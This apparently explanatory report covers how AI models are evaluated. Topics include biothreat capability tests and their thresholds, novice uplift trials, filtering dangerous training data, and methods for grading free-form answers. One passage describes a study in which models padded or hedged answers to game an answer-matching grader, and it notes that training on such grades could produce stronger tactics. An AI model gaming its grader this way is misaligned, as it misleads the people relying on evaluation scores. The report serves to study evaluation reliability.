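| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions, select every true statement | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short-answer questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 questions with four options | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short-answer questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

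Three of the scores in the last column are above the threshold, so OpenAI takes the precaution of treating Astra as High. One of the three is from TroubleshootingBench, which doesn't supply possible answers, so the decision doesn't rest only on multiple-choice tests.

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model may refuse to give an answer that it knows. This matters most on the tacit knowledge test, where Astra's raw score of 63% is well below the threshold and would have been falsely reassuring. Astra refused or gave deliberately incomplete answers to 16 of the 60 questions. Counting all 16 as correct gives an upper bound, but leaving them out still gives a score of 86% (38 of 44).

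### Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols

ProtocolQA comes from LAB-Bench, a collection of biology tests by the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question presents a published laboratory protocol with a serious mistake added, describes the disappointing result and asks how to fix the procedure. The original questions are multiple-choice, but OpenAI rewrote 108 of them as short-answer questions because that made the test harder and more realistic.

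OpenAI set the threshold by giving the short-answer version to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The 80th percentile of their scores was 54%, and Astra scored about 9 points lower even when refusals were counted as correct.

OpenAI doesn't report Astra's score on the original questions, so the effect of the format is unknown. Guessing alone could have raised Astra's score above the experts' 54%. With four options per question (an illustrative number), guessing would raise it from 45.4% to 59%. But the experts could guess too, which would raise their score to about 66%, so a developer has to test the model and the experts in the same format.

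Astra did better on TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists wrote questions about unpublished protocols they had used. It beat the test's threshold by 12 points before any adjustment for refusals. This is surprising, because a model should be more familiar with the published protocols in ProtocolQA. One possible reason is that the thresholds are imprecise. Only 12 experts took TroubleshootingBench, so the 80th percentile of their scores is roughly the third-best score.

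SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, reports much higher scores on ProtocolQA Open-Ended. The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* gives a score of 87.0%, and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* gives 79.6% for its successor. SpaceXAI doesn't give the number of questions, but these percentages equal 94 and 86 out of 108, so it may have used the same set as OpenAI. If so, the newer model answered eight fewer questions correctly, which could be chance.

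The 34-point difference between Grok 4.6's score and Astra's adjusted score is too large to be due to chance, but it may not reflect a difference in ability. In SpaceXAI's version, the model has to identify the single most important mistake, which may be easier than saying how to fix the procedure, and the company doesn't describe its grading. SpaceXAI also interprets a high score differently, treating 87.0% as a sign of broad scientific competence and not as evidence that the model would help anyone make a weapon.

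Other test makers are also moving to free-form questions. LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, uses free-form tasks in more realistic settings, according to *K-Bench* (2026).

### WMDP and its stricter subsets

WMDP is a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, with sections on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are meant to be harmless, but someone who can answer them probably also knows things that are more dangerous. The biology section has 1,273 questions with four options each, and Grok 4.6 scores 90.0% on it.

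*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that many of these questions are easy to answer without the relevant knowledge. Always picking the longest option gets 46% right. Three language models that saw the options but not the questions scored between 50% and 55%, compared with 25% for random guessing. All three picked the correct option on 405 questions (31.8% of the test), compared with about 20 expected if each had guessed independently at random. At least one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, is unlikely to have memorized the answers, because its training data reportedly ends before WMDP was released.

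O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a stricter test. They needed it to measure whether removing documents about dangerous biology from the training data can keep a model ignorant of the subject. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered data and others on filtered data. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The weak filter was the same in that phase but less strict in the short final phase.

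| Training data | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

Filtering removed about the same share of the model's advantage over guessing on the stricter test as on the full test, or slightly more. The drops in points were smaller on the stricter test, but the unfiltered model also scored only 18 points above chance there, compared with 28 on the full test. The strong filter lowered the score by 12.9 points on the full test and 8.5 on the stricter one, which was 46% and 47% of the model's advantage. The weak filter lowered it by 11.6 and 9.3 points, or 42% and 51% of the advantage.

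The 405 removed questions tested some biology as well as exam tricks, since removing biology documents from the training data lowered scores on them by 17 to 24 points. A model may need some biology to tell which option is plausible, or some of these questions may be easy. The 868 remaining questions may still contain clues that stronger models can use, as Ovcharov's screened law questions did.

O'Brien's team also built a test in which the model gets only the question, without the list of options. The researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjusted for length, and count the most probable one as its choice. The model can't compare the options, but the test isn't fully free-form, because the model doesn't have to produce an answer and blind guessing would still get 25%. The researchers dropped 197 questions that depend on seeing the options together,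 such as those with "all of the above", which left 1,076.

On this version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. A developer using the multiple-choice test would conclude that the filter left about half the dangerous knowledge in place, while one using this version might conclude that it removed all of it. Neither conclusion is certain, because a model could select the correct fact from a list without assigning it the highest probability as a continuation of the question.

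The choice of format also affected which safeguard looked better. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice test, and filtering did slightly better on the version without visible options. When the researchers attacked the filtered models by altering their internal activity, multiple-choice scores rose but scores on the other version didn't. They suspect the attack taught the models general tactics for multiple-choice questions rather than biology.

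A low score in either format can still understate the danger if the model has access to a search engine. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search engine without the model, so the model may add little danger.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test is harder to pass by guessing. Each question describes a problem in a virology laboratory, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. Several can be true, and a response earns credit only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. A random guess succeeds about 3% of the time with five statements and about 0.1% of the time with ten.

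This scoring also magnifies differences in knowledge. In a study by SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplies the questions to OpenAI, 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%. On questions with five statements, someone who judged each statement correctly 74% of the time, independently, would score 22%. Someone who was right 89% of the time would score 56%, which is Astra's score before adjusting for refusals. Astra's score is two and a half times the experts' average, but a difference of 15 percentage points in accuracy per statement could produce that gap.

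The test still supplies the possible explanations, whereas a novice with a failed experiment would need the model to generate them. But models also do well on some free-form questions about specialised biology. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives that model's score as about 54% on the virology test and 68% on World-Class Bio, a free-form test of facts that only a handful of specialists know. The model scored higher than every human expert on both.

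Scores from different reports may not cover the same questions. OpenAI used 322 questions, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a full test of 279 and leaves out the 172 that need images. Experts scored 21.1% on the remaining 107, close to their average on the full test.

Developers also disagree about what score is dangerous. OpenAI's threshold is 31%, about the 80th percentile of expert scores. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4%, but SpaceXAI places it below its safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge. SpaceXAI concludes that the model would give limited practical help to someone already trained. OpenAI's threshold concerns novices, who might gain more from the same answers or be unable to use them.

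### Novices in the laboratory

A trial can directly measure whether language models help novices. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They chose these models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA and the Virology Capabilities Test. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

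Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that model the process of making a virus. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but no protocols, so they had to work out the steps and choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

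The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%.

These numbers are too small to show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People who had the models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

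Language models helped much more when the whole task took place on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks that required no laboratory work. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had also taken. The ratios from the two studies aren't strictly comparable, partly because if 55% of people can complete a task without a model, a model can't raise the success rate by a factor of more than 1.8. But the contrast suggests that success at answering questions about laboratory work poorly predicts success at doing it.

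Some of the loss came from the models' mistakes. On a DNA assembly task, they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models ordered materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right ones. An expert might have noticed the errors. Practical skills were another obstacle, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

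Many participants may also not have used the models well. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, as in Bean and colleagues' trial of medical advice. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image. But people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells. This is only weak evidence that more use wouldn't have helped, since struggling participants may have asked more questions.

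Developers have released much stronger models since the summer of 2025, and people have had more practice with them, so the trial can't show that a current model would give a novice little help. OpenAI keeps its High safeguards on Astra for now but accepts that further laboratory trials could change that decision.

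## Grading free-form answers

A free-form score is only as reliable as its grading, and differences in grading may partly explain why OpenAI and SpaceXAI got very different scores on the free-form ProtocolQA questions.

The table lists the main grading methods, starting with those that leave the least to the grader's judgement.

| Method | How it works | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or symbolic comparison | A program checks whether two strings, numbers or expressions are equal | Names, dates, mathematics | Rejects correct answers in an unexpected form |
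| Running code | A program runs the response on tests | Software | Tests can be incomplete or wrong |
| Answer matching | A language model compares the response with a reference answer | Short answers in ordinary language with one correct meaning | Rejects correct answers that differ from the reference |
| Rubric | A model or a person checks a list of criteria | Essays, advice, analysis | Depends on the criteria and their weights |
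| Model judge without a reference | A language model decides whether the response is right | Tasks with many correct answers that are easy to check | Accepts plausible wrong answers |
| Human experts | People who know the subject read the response | High-stakes answers, and checking the other methods | Slow and expensive, and experts disagree |

An evaluator should usually choose the first method in the table that suits the answers, because its scores are easier to reproduce. The choice depends more on the kind of answer than on the subject. A medical question that asks for a dose may need only a numerical comparison, while one that asks how to explain the treatment to a frightened patient needs a rubric or a doctor to grade it.

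### Answer matching

In answer matching, a language model called the matcher decides only whether a response means the same as the reference answer. Chandak and colleagues did this in four steps:

1. They kept questions that make sense without options and have only one correct answer. The correct option became the reference answer.
2. They gave the model under test the question alone. Reasoning models had to mark off their final answer, and only that part counted.
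3. They gave the matcher the question, the reference answer and the response.
4. The matcher replied 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The share of 1s was the model's score.

Under the matcher's instructions, a response matches if it contains at least as much information as the reference answer, in any wording. It can be more specific, so the response "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but not the reverse. A number must be within 1% of the reference. The matcher must not consider whether the response is correct.

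The earlier question about the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas expands has a reference answer of 0 J/K. The response "The gas gains as much as its surroundings lose, so there is no net change" should pass, but a program that searches for the number 0 would reject it. Gemma's answer of 2.89 J/K should fail, but a judge without the reference answer might well accept it, because Gemma used a standard formula and only left out the surroundings.

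This question also shows a small flaw in the 1% rule, which divides the difference between the two numbers by their average. When the reference is zero, every other number is 200% off, however small, and zero gives 0/0. A language model will presumably still mark zero as correct, but a program would need an exception.

### Scott's pi

The simplest way to assess a grader is to count how often it agrees with one that people trust. But a useless grader can do well on this measure. If 70% of responses are correct, a grader that accepts everything is right 70% of the time. Chandak and colleagues therefore used Scott's pi, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance:

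π = (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e).

P_o is the observed agreement. If m is the average of the two graders' acceptance rates, the agreement expected by chance is P_e = m² + (1 − m)². The chance-corrected agreement score is 1 when the graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance.

Suppose an expert accepts 70 of 100 responses and rejects 30. Grader A accepts all 100. Grader B accepts 66 of the responses the expert accepted and 4 of those the expert rejected.

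| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses accepted | 100 | 70 |
| Observed agreement, P_o | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Average acceptance rate, m | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Chance agreement, P_e | 0.745 | 0.58 |
| Scott's pi | −0.18 | 0.81 |

Many studies use a similar measure, Cohen's kappa, which calculates chance agreement from each grader's own acceptance rate. Kappa is also 0.81 for Grader B, but exactly 0 for Grader A. Chandak's team preferred pi because kappa penalizes a grader less for accepting too many or too few responses overall.

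### What a reference answer adds

Chandak's team first compared grading methods on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. They used responses from Qwen2.5-7B and measured each method's agreement with the program:

| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters as matcher | 0.97 |
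| DeepSeek V3 as judge without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the problems | 0.26 |
| Choosing the option the model finds most probable, without showing it the list | 0.07 |

Having the reference answer mattered far more than the size of the grader. It raised DeepSeek V3's score as a grader from 0.72 to 0.98, and a model about 400 times smaller did almost as well with the reference. A judge without a reference more or less has to solve the problem to know whether the response is right, while a matcher only has to compare the response with the reference.

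Checking a letter involves almost no grading error, so the 0.26 for multiple choice means that success on a problem with options was a poor guide to success on the same problem without them. When the two results differed, the model was right with options and wrong without them 85% of the time.

The last method resembles the biology test in which O'Brien's team withheld the options and compared the probabilities of the four answers. That team used other models and questions, but the last method's pi of 0.07 is a good reason not to treat such a test as a substitute for free-form questions.

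### Agreement with people, and the cost

For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, two of the researchers determined the correct verdicts by hand, grading 800 responses to MMLU-Pro and 792 to GPQA Diamond, where four models each answered all 198 questions. They worked independently, with web search and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro response. The comparison used only questions that both considered clear enough to answer without the answer options.

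Even a small model, Qwen3-4B, agreed with a human grader nearly as well as two humans agreed with each other when it compared answers with a reference answer. Larger DeepSeek and Llama models given the same task fell within the range of human disagreement. Models that judged answers without a reference did worse, and multiple-choice results agreed least with the human verdicts. When DeepSeek V3 and o4-mini acted as judges, over 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers. Free-form scores from such judges are therefore likely to be too high, which would hide part of the gap between multiple-choice and free-form performance.

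The comparison favours matching somewhat, because the human graders also worked from the reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, the humans and the matcher will make the same mistake, and a judge that grades the response correctly will appear wrong. But wrong reference answers would have to be very common to explain the whole difference.

Answer matching was also cheap. Testing 17 models on free-form questions cost no more than testing them on multiple-choice questions when DeepSeek V3 was the matcher, and it cost less when Llama 4 Scout was. Most of the cost comes from generating the tested models' responses, and every model wrote more when it was given options.

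### Answers that a matcher can misjudge

A matcher can fail when a question has several correct answers. If the question asks for a prime number between 20 and 30 and the reference answer is 23, a matcher that follows its instructions will reject 29. The benchmark's makers can list every correct answer, or drop the reference and have the grader check the response directly. A direct check is easy for primes, and in some tasks it is far easier than matching. Chandak and colleagues give the example of designing a network with a certain property. A program can quickly test for the property, but deciding whether two networks are the same may be hard.

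Hedged answers are harder to grade because they can contain both right and wrong suggestions, so graders need a rule for them. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used GPT-4o as a grader, with instructions to accept a response if any part of it agreed with the correct answer, unless the response also contradicted that answer or endorsed a known wrong one. On 235 responses, GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with one author's 90.2% of the time and with another's 86.0% of the time.

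Accepting any relevant suggestion as correct suits chatty answers, but it can reward a model for listing possibilities. In Bean's trial of medical advice, this rule would have counted many conversations as successes even though the participant named the wrong condition in the end. An evaluator who wants to know whether advice is usable should ask for one final answer or deduct marks for wrong suggestions.

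A model might also write its answers to get higher marks from the grader. In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) instructed two models to pad their answers, to hedge when unsure, or to give the correct answer first and then contradict it. Four matchers graded the answers, and these tactics usually lowered scores. When the matcher could only accept or reject, hedging turned a rejected answer into an accepted one on at most 9% of GPQA Diamond questions. When the matcher could give partial credit, hedging raised the mark on 13% to 49% of them, though even a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counted.

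This is only mildly reassuring. One question was how the wavelengths of light from a lithium ion compare with those from hydrogen. The ordinary answer correctly said they were one ninth as long, while the hedged version said only that they were shorter. Any careful grader would reject the second, so the lower scores partly reflect worse answers rather than the matcher's ability to detect a trick. The researchers also used fixed instructions, whereas a developer who trains a model on a matcher's grades could unintentionally produce much more effective tactics. Chandak's team suggests also publishing multiple-choice scores, because a model that excels only when another language model grades it would then look suspicious.

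The choice of matcher mattered more than any of the tactics. Google's Gemma 2 2B accepted far more answers than the other three matchers, and on some question sets it accepted every response. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 worked very well as a matcher on MATH, but that doesn't mean every small model would.

### Marking essays against a model answer

A legal essay can't match a reference answer as a short phrase can, so LEXam's graders scored how closely each essay followed the professor's answer. To test this method, Fan and colleagues had three legal experts each give the same 50 answers a score out of 10. Each expert spent about 10 hours, or 12 minutes per answer. At that pace, scoring one model's answers to all 2,541 test questions would take an expert more than 500 hours.

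The three experts' marks had an average correlation of 0.70 and differed by 1.95 points on average. The researchers compared the experts with a panel of three language models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-32B, using the lowest of the models' marks as the panel's mark. They left out each expert in turn and checked whether that expert or the panel came closer to the average of the other two experts. The panel came closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers in the three comparisons.

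| Grader | Share of comparisons in which it came closer than the expert |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 78% |
| Panel, lowest of three marks | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 66% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53% |
| The same mark of 3 or 4 for every answer | 51% |

The last row shows how easy it is to get near 50%, and Qwen3-32B barely beat it. The panel did clearly better than any of its members. Taking the lowest mark seems to help because the individual models gave marks that were too high. It also limits favouritism, since Qwen3-32B gave its own answers higher marks than the other graders did.

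Taking the lowest of three marks could make a better set of graders too harsh. If the graders are right on average but their marks vary independently with a standard deviation of one point, the lowest mark will be about 0.85 points too low on average. Anyone who replaces GPT-4o with a stricter model should therefore repeat the check.

The panel's result is probably somewhat inflated. The experts were co-authors of the study, and the researchers chose this panel from twelve alternatives using the same 50 answers, so some of its lead over the experts may not carry over to new essays.

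### Scoring with a rubric

A rubric replaces the overall mark with many smaller decisions. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics to grade responses in conversations about health. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, with positive points for things a good answer contains and negative points for errors. A language model then decides whether the response meets each criterion. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts part of the benchmark for Japan, describes the scoring. The score for a conversation is the total points for the criteria met, divided by the highest total possible. A model's overall score is the average over conversations, limited to the range 0 to 1.

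Here is a made-up rubric for someone who asks about sudden chest pain, applied to two responses:

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Explains that the pain could be a heart attack | +6 | Not met | Met |
| Asks whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw | +4 | Met | Met |
| Recommends a medicine without asking about allergies | −5 | Met | Not met |
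| Score | | (10 + 4 − 5)/20 = 45% | (6 + 4)/20 = 50% |

Response B scores higher, although it leaves out the advice to call an ambulance. Giving that advice a larger weight would fix this case, but a single average can still hide a dangerous omission. Developers should also report how often a model meets the few most important criteria.

The grading criteria themselves can be wrong. Hisada's team compared a machine translation of HealthBench's rubrics with a version revised by Japanese physicians. A Claude Opus 5.5 response about chest pain scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the revised one. The original conversation was in Brazilian Portuguese, and the translated rubric still gave points for Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 responses from 18 models earned those points, but 48 did when the criterion named the Japanese number instead.

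More than a third of the problems the team corrected were in HealthBench's original rubrics. One criterion subtracted 8 points for good first-aid instructions, and one rubric added 7 points and subtracted 10 for stopping the same medicine. Even a grader that applied these criteria perfectly would produce a wrong score.

### How far rubric graders agree with experts

Physicians often disagree about whether a response meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician verdicts and found disagreement in 22.5% of cases. Physicians agreed in the other 77.5%, but two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance, because they marked criteria as met 77% of the time. Since nearly every case had two graders, Scott's pi, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36. HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1,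 agreed with physicians roughly as well as they agreed with each other, which is therefore only weak evidence that it grades accurately.

Differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so little of the disagreement comes from some physicians being stricter than others. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations might therefore help a little, but most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

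Hisada and colleagues tested nine versions of newer models as graders. Two physicians first gave 911 verdicts each on the same criteria, and the research team settled their disagreements to produce 997 reference verdicts. The models then graded the same responses. On balanced F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, Qwen3.8-27B scored highest at 0.851 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored lowest at 0.795. The two physicians scored 0.756 against each other.

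Despite this result, the physicians may have been about as accurate as the best models. The models' verdicts were compared with a reference set from which review had removed many individual mistakes, while each physician's verdicts were compared with the other's uncorrected ones. If each physician is right 86% of the time and they err independently, they agree in 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of cases, which is the observed rate.

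Errors on single criteria can add up. The best grader's score for a conversation differed from the physicians' score by 14 points on average. The score for any one conversation is therefore rough, but an average over many conversations can still be fairly accurate if the errors cancel out.

Language models seem to agree with human graders more on simple decisions than on fine scales. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and Tang, 2026) used Qwen2.5-72B to mark short science answers. The model agreed strongly with experts on whether answers were right or wrong, but agreement weakened as the marking scale became finer. In *iRULER* (2026), a rubric raised a model's agreement with two writing tutors on essay scores from 0.76 to 0.88, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises larger differences more.

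Graders can be consistent without being right. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's repeated verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with two other strong models on rubric verdicts with kappas of 0.75 and 0.84, but such models could make the same mistakes. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics increased agreement among model judges but not their agreement with people, so agreement between models can't replace a check by experts.

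### Correcting a score for grading errors

If people check a sample of a grader's verdicts, they can estimate how far its errors shift the final score. Suppose the grader accepts a fraction s of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones. A model whose true accuracy is θ will then get, on average, a reported score of

r = θs + (1 − θ)f.

With s = 0.95, f = 0.10 and a true accuracy of 40%, the reported score is 0.38 + 0.06 = 44%. Solving for θ recovers the true accuracy:

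θ = (r − f)/(s − f) = (0.44 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) = 0.40.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In the 2025 paper's notation, it is (r + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1), where q₁ is s and q₀ is 1 − f, the share of wrong answers that the grader rejects.

The same grader can make one model look better than it is and another look worse:

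| True accuracy | Reported score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 27% |
| 40% | 44% |
| 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 86.5% |

Grading errors can make the gap between multiple-choice and free-form scores look too small for a weak model, because the grader mistakenly accepts some of its many wrong answers. They can make the gap look too large for a strong model, because the grader mistakenly rejects some of its many right answers. Suppose a grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. If a model scores 70% with options and truly gets 40% without them, its gap appears to be 26 points instead of 30. If another model scores 95% with options and truly gets 90% without them, its gap appears to be 8.5 points instead of 5.

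The correction adds uncertainty because s and f are estimates. If people check 100 right and 100 wrong answers in the 40% example, the corrected score has a margin of error of about 4.6 points, even with unlimited test questions. That is slightly more than the 4-point error the correction removes. Checking four times as many answers would halve the margin. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the human checks unevenly. In this example, the best division is about two wrong answers for every right one, since most of the uncertainty comes from f.

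A grader's error rates can also differ between models. Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 40%, and the grader accepts 95% of correct answers from each. It accepts 10% of the first model's wrong answers but 20% of the second's, which are more persuasive. The second model's reported score is then 50%. Correcting that score with the grader's error rates for the first model gives (0.50 − 0.10)/0.85 = 47%, so the second model appears 7 points better although the two are equally accurate.

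Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case when comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro's biology questions. One judge, Mistral Large, had an s − f of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it accepted Gemma's right answers only slightly more often than Gemma's wrong ones. On these questions, using the same error rates for both models could make the more accurate model look worse, with high apparent confidence. People therefore need to check answers from every model in a comparison. Even then, a small mistake in either rate can change the result greatly when s − f is close to zero, because the correction divides by it.

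## When the gap is small, reversed or caused by the conversion

Removing the options can lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. The question may become unclear, or the grader may reject good answers. In other tests the gap disappears or reverses, sometimes because the multiple-choice score is too low.

### A question that needs its options

Cocchieri and colleagues converted a medical question about which step is most directly necessary for a beating muscle cell to relax. The options are sodium ions flowing in, calcium ions flowing in from outside the cell, calcium ions flowing in from the sarcoplasmic reticulum (the cell's internal calcium store), and calcium ions flowing out. The last option is correct, but it is also the only one in which ions flow out, so a model might pick it with little knowledge of physiology.

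The free-form version asks only for the most direct necessary component of relaxation. One good answer is that the cell pumps calcium back into its internal store, which is how heart muscle cells clear most of it. Another is that calcium detaches from troponin, the protein that switches contraction on. A grader whose reference answer is that calcium flows out of the cell could reject both, although anyone who knew either fact would probably pick the right option from the list.

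| Fault | In this question | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague stem | It could be asking for an ion movement, a pump or a protein | Ask people who know the subject to answer it without options |
| Several right answers | Two other answers are defensible | Have an expert judge the rejected answers without seeing the reference answer |
| Strict grader | "Calcium returns to the store" may not match "calcium flows out" | Have people recheck a sample of rejections |
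| Less reasoning | The model may reply with a short phrase | Compare how much the model writes in each format, then repeat the test with equal limits |

An easier way to find the first two faults is to look for rejected answers that several strong models share. But models can also make the same mistake. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* found similar wrong answers from the chatbots of all four companies it tested. One question was about the percentage of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The reference answer, from a BBC Hindi article, was 7%, but English-language sources give 10% to 12%. A person has to decide whether the question or the model is at fault.

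Strict grading is a particular problem when a program accepts only an exact match. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) had a language model recheck answers that exact matching had rejected. The model accepted more than half of them for every type of answer except dates. It probably accepted some wrongly, because it was more lenient than people on questions about someone's job, where an answer may list more or fewer jobs than the reference.

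### Correct answers that earn no credit

Multiple-choice grading can fail too, because a program has to find the chosen letter before it can check it. A program that looks for "Answer: B" would miss a response that ends with "the second option is right". Cocchieri and colleagues cite *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that a model's accuracy can change with the prompt and the method used to extract its answer.

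Another approach skips the written response and compares the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D as its next token. This always produces a letter, even when the model was about to write something else. It can also check the wrong token. Llama 3 treats "A" with and without a space before it as different tokens, and *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a popular evaluation program checks the one without the space, although the model is more likely to produce the one with it. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which changing how such spaces were handled shifted accuracy by up to 11% and altered the ranking of models.

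Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways ...*, checked the models' working as well as their final answers. They gave five models 300 primary-school maths problems from a collection called GSM8K, both as free-form questions and with five options. The last option was always "something else". In the version shown here, it was never correct:

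| Model | Free-form | Five options | Predicted by blind guessing | Correct working when given options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 91.3% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6% | 83.7% | 83.7% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3% | 77.3% | 80.3% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 58.7% | 67.3% | 66.9% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48.0% | 10.7% | 58.4% | 46.3% |

The first four models showed no clear gain from the options beyond what blind guessing would give them. This makes sense for simple word problems, because checking an option takes about the same arithmetic as finding the answer.

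Llama 3.2 1B worked 46% of the problems correctly but got credit for only 11%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The grading program required the letter of the correct option, so it probably gave no credit for responses that stated only the number. Song and colleagues also describe models that solved a problem correctly and then chose the wrong option, for example after a faulty unit conversion.

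Across three versions of the multiple-choice test, free-form scores were significantly higher in 8 of 15 comparisons and significantly lower in 2. But four of those eight come from a version in which "something else" was always the correct answer. On that version, GPT-3.5 scored 17% and Gemma scored 2%. Some models kept recalculating until they reached one of the listed numbers. These results show that the models avoided one unusual option, much as some coding models in the CodeMMLU study avoided option A.

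A review of 42 studies on ear, nose and throat medicine, *Generative AI for Personalized Learning Platforms in Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Education* (Zhong, Cao and Zhou, 2026), seems to offer broader evidence that answer options lower scores. It reports several studies in which models did worse on multiple-choice questions than on "single-choice" or open-ended ones. In one, ChatGPT got over 60% of single-choice questions right but only about a third of the multiple-choice ones.

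The contrast with single-choice questions suggests that these multiple-choice questions could have several correct options and that the model had to select all of them. A model that judges each of five options independently with 80% accuracy gets all five right 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. The low scores may therefore come from a stricter scoring rule, and they are weak evidence about performance on ordinary questions with one correct option.

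### Comparing accuracy with quality ratings

A free-form score can also look higher because it measures something other than accuracy. Once a day for a week, Al-waqeerah, Bashah and colleagues (2026), in *AI in respiratory care*, asked six chatbots the same 90 questions about a guideline for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Thirty were yes/no questions, 30 had four options and 30 were open-ended.

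The chatbots answered 92.1% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Each open-ended answer earned 1 point if it fully followed the guideline, 0.7 if it gave the main recommendation but left out details, and 0.3 if it lacked the main recommendation. The average open-ended score was 94.4%, which would put the gap at about −2 points. But under this scoring, a chatbot that never gave the main recommendation would still score 30%. If only fully correct answers counted, the open-ended score would be 83.2% and the gap about +9 points. Neither gap measures the effect of format alone, because the two sets of questions were different.

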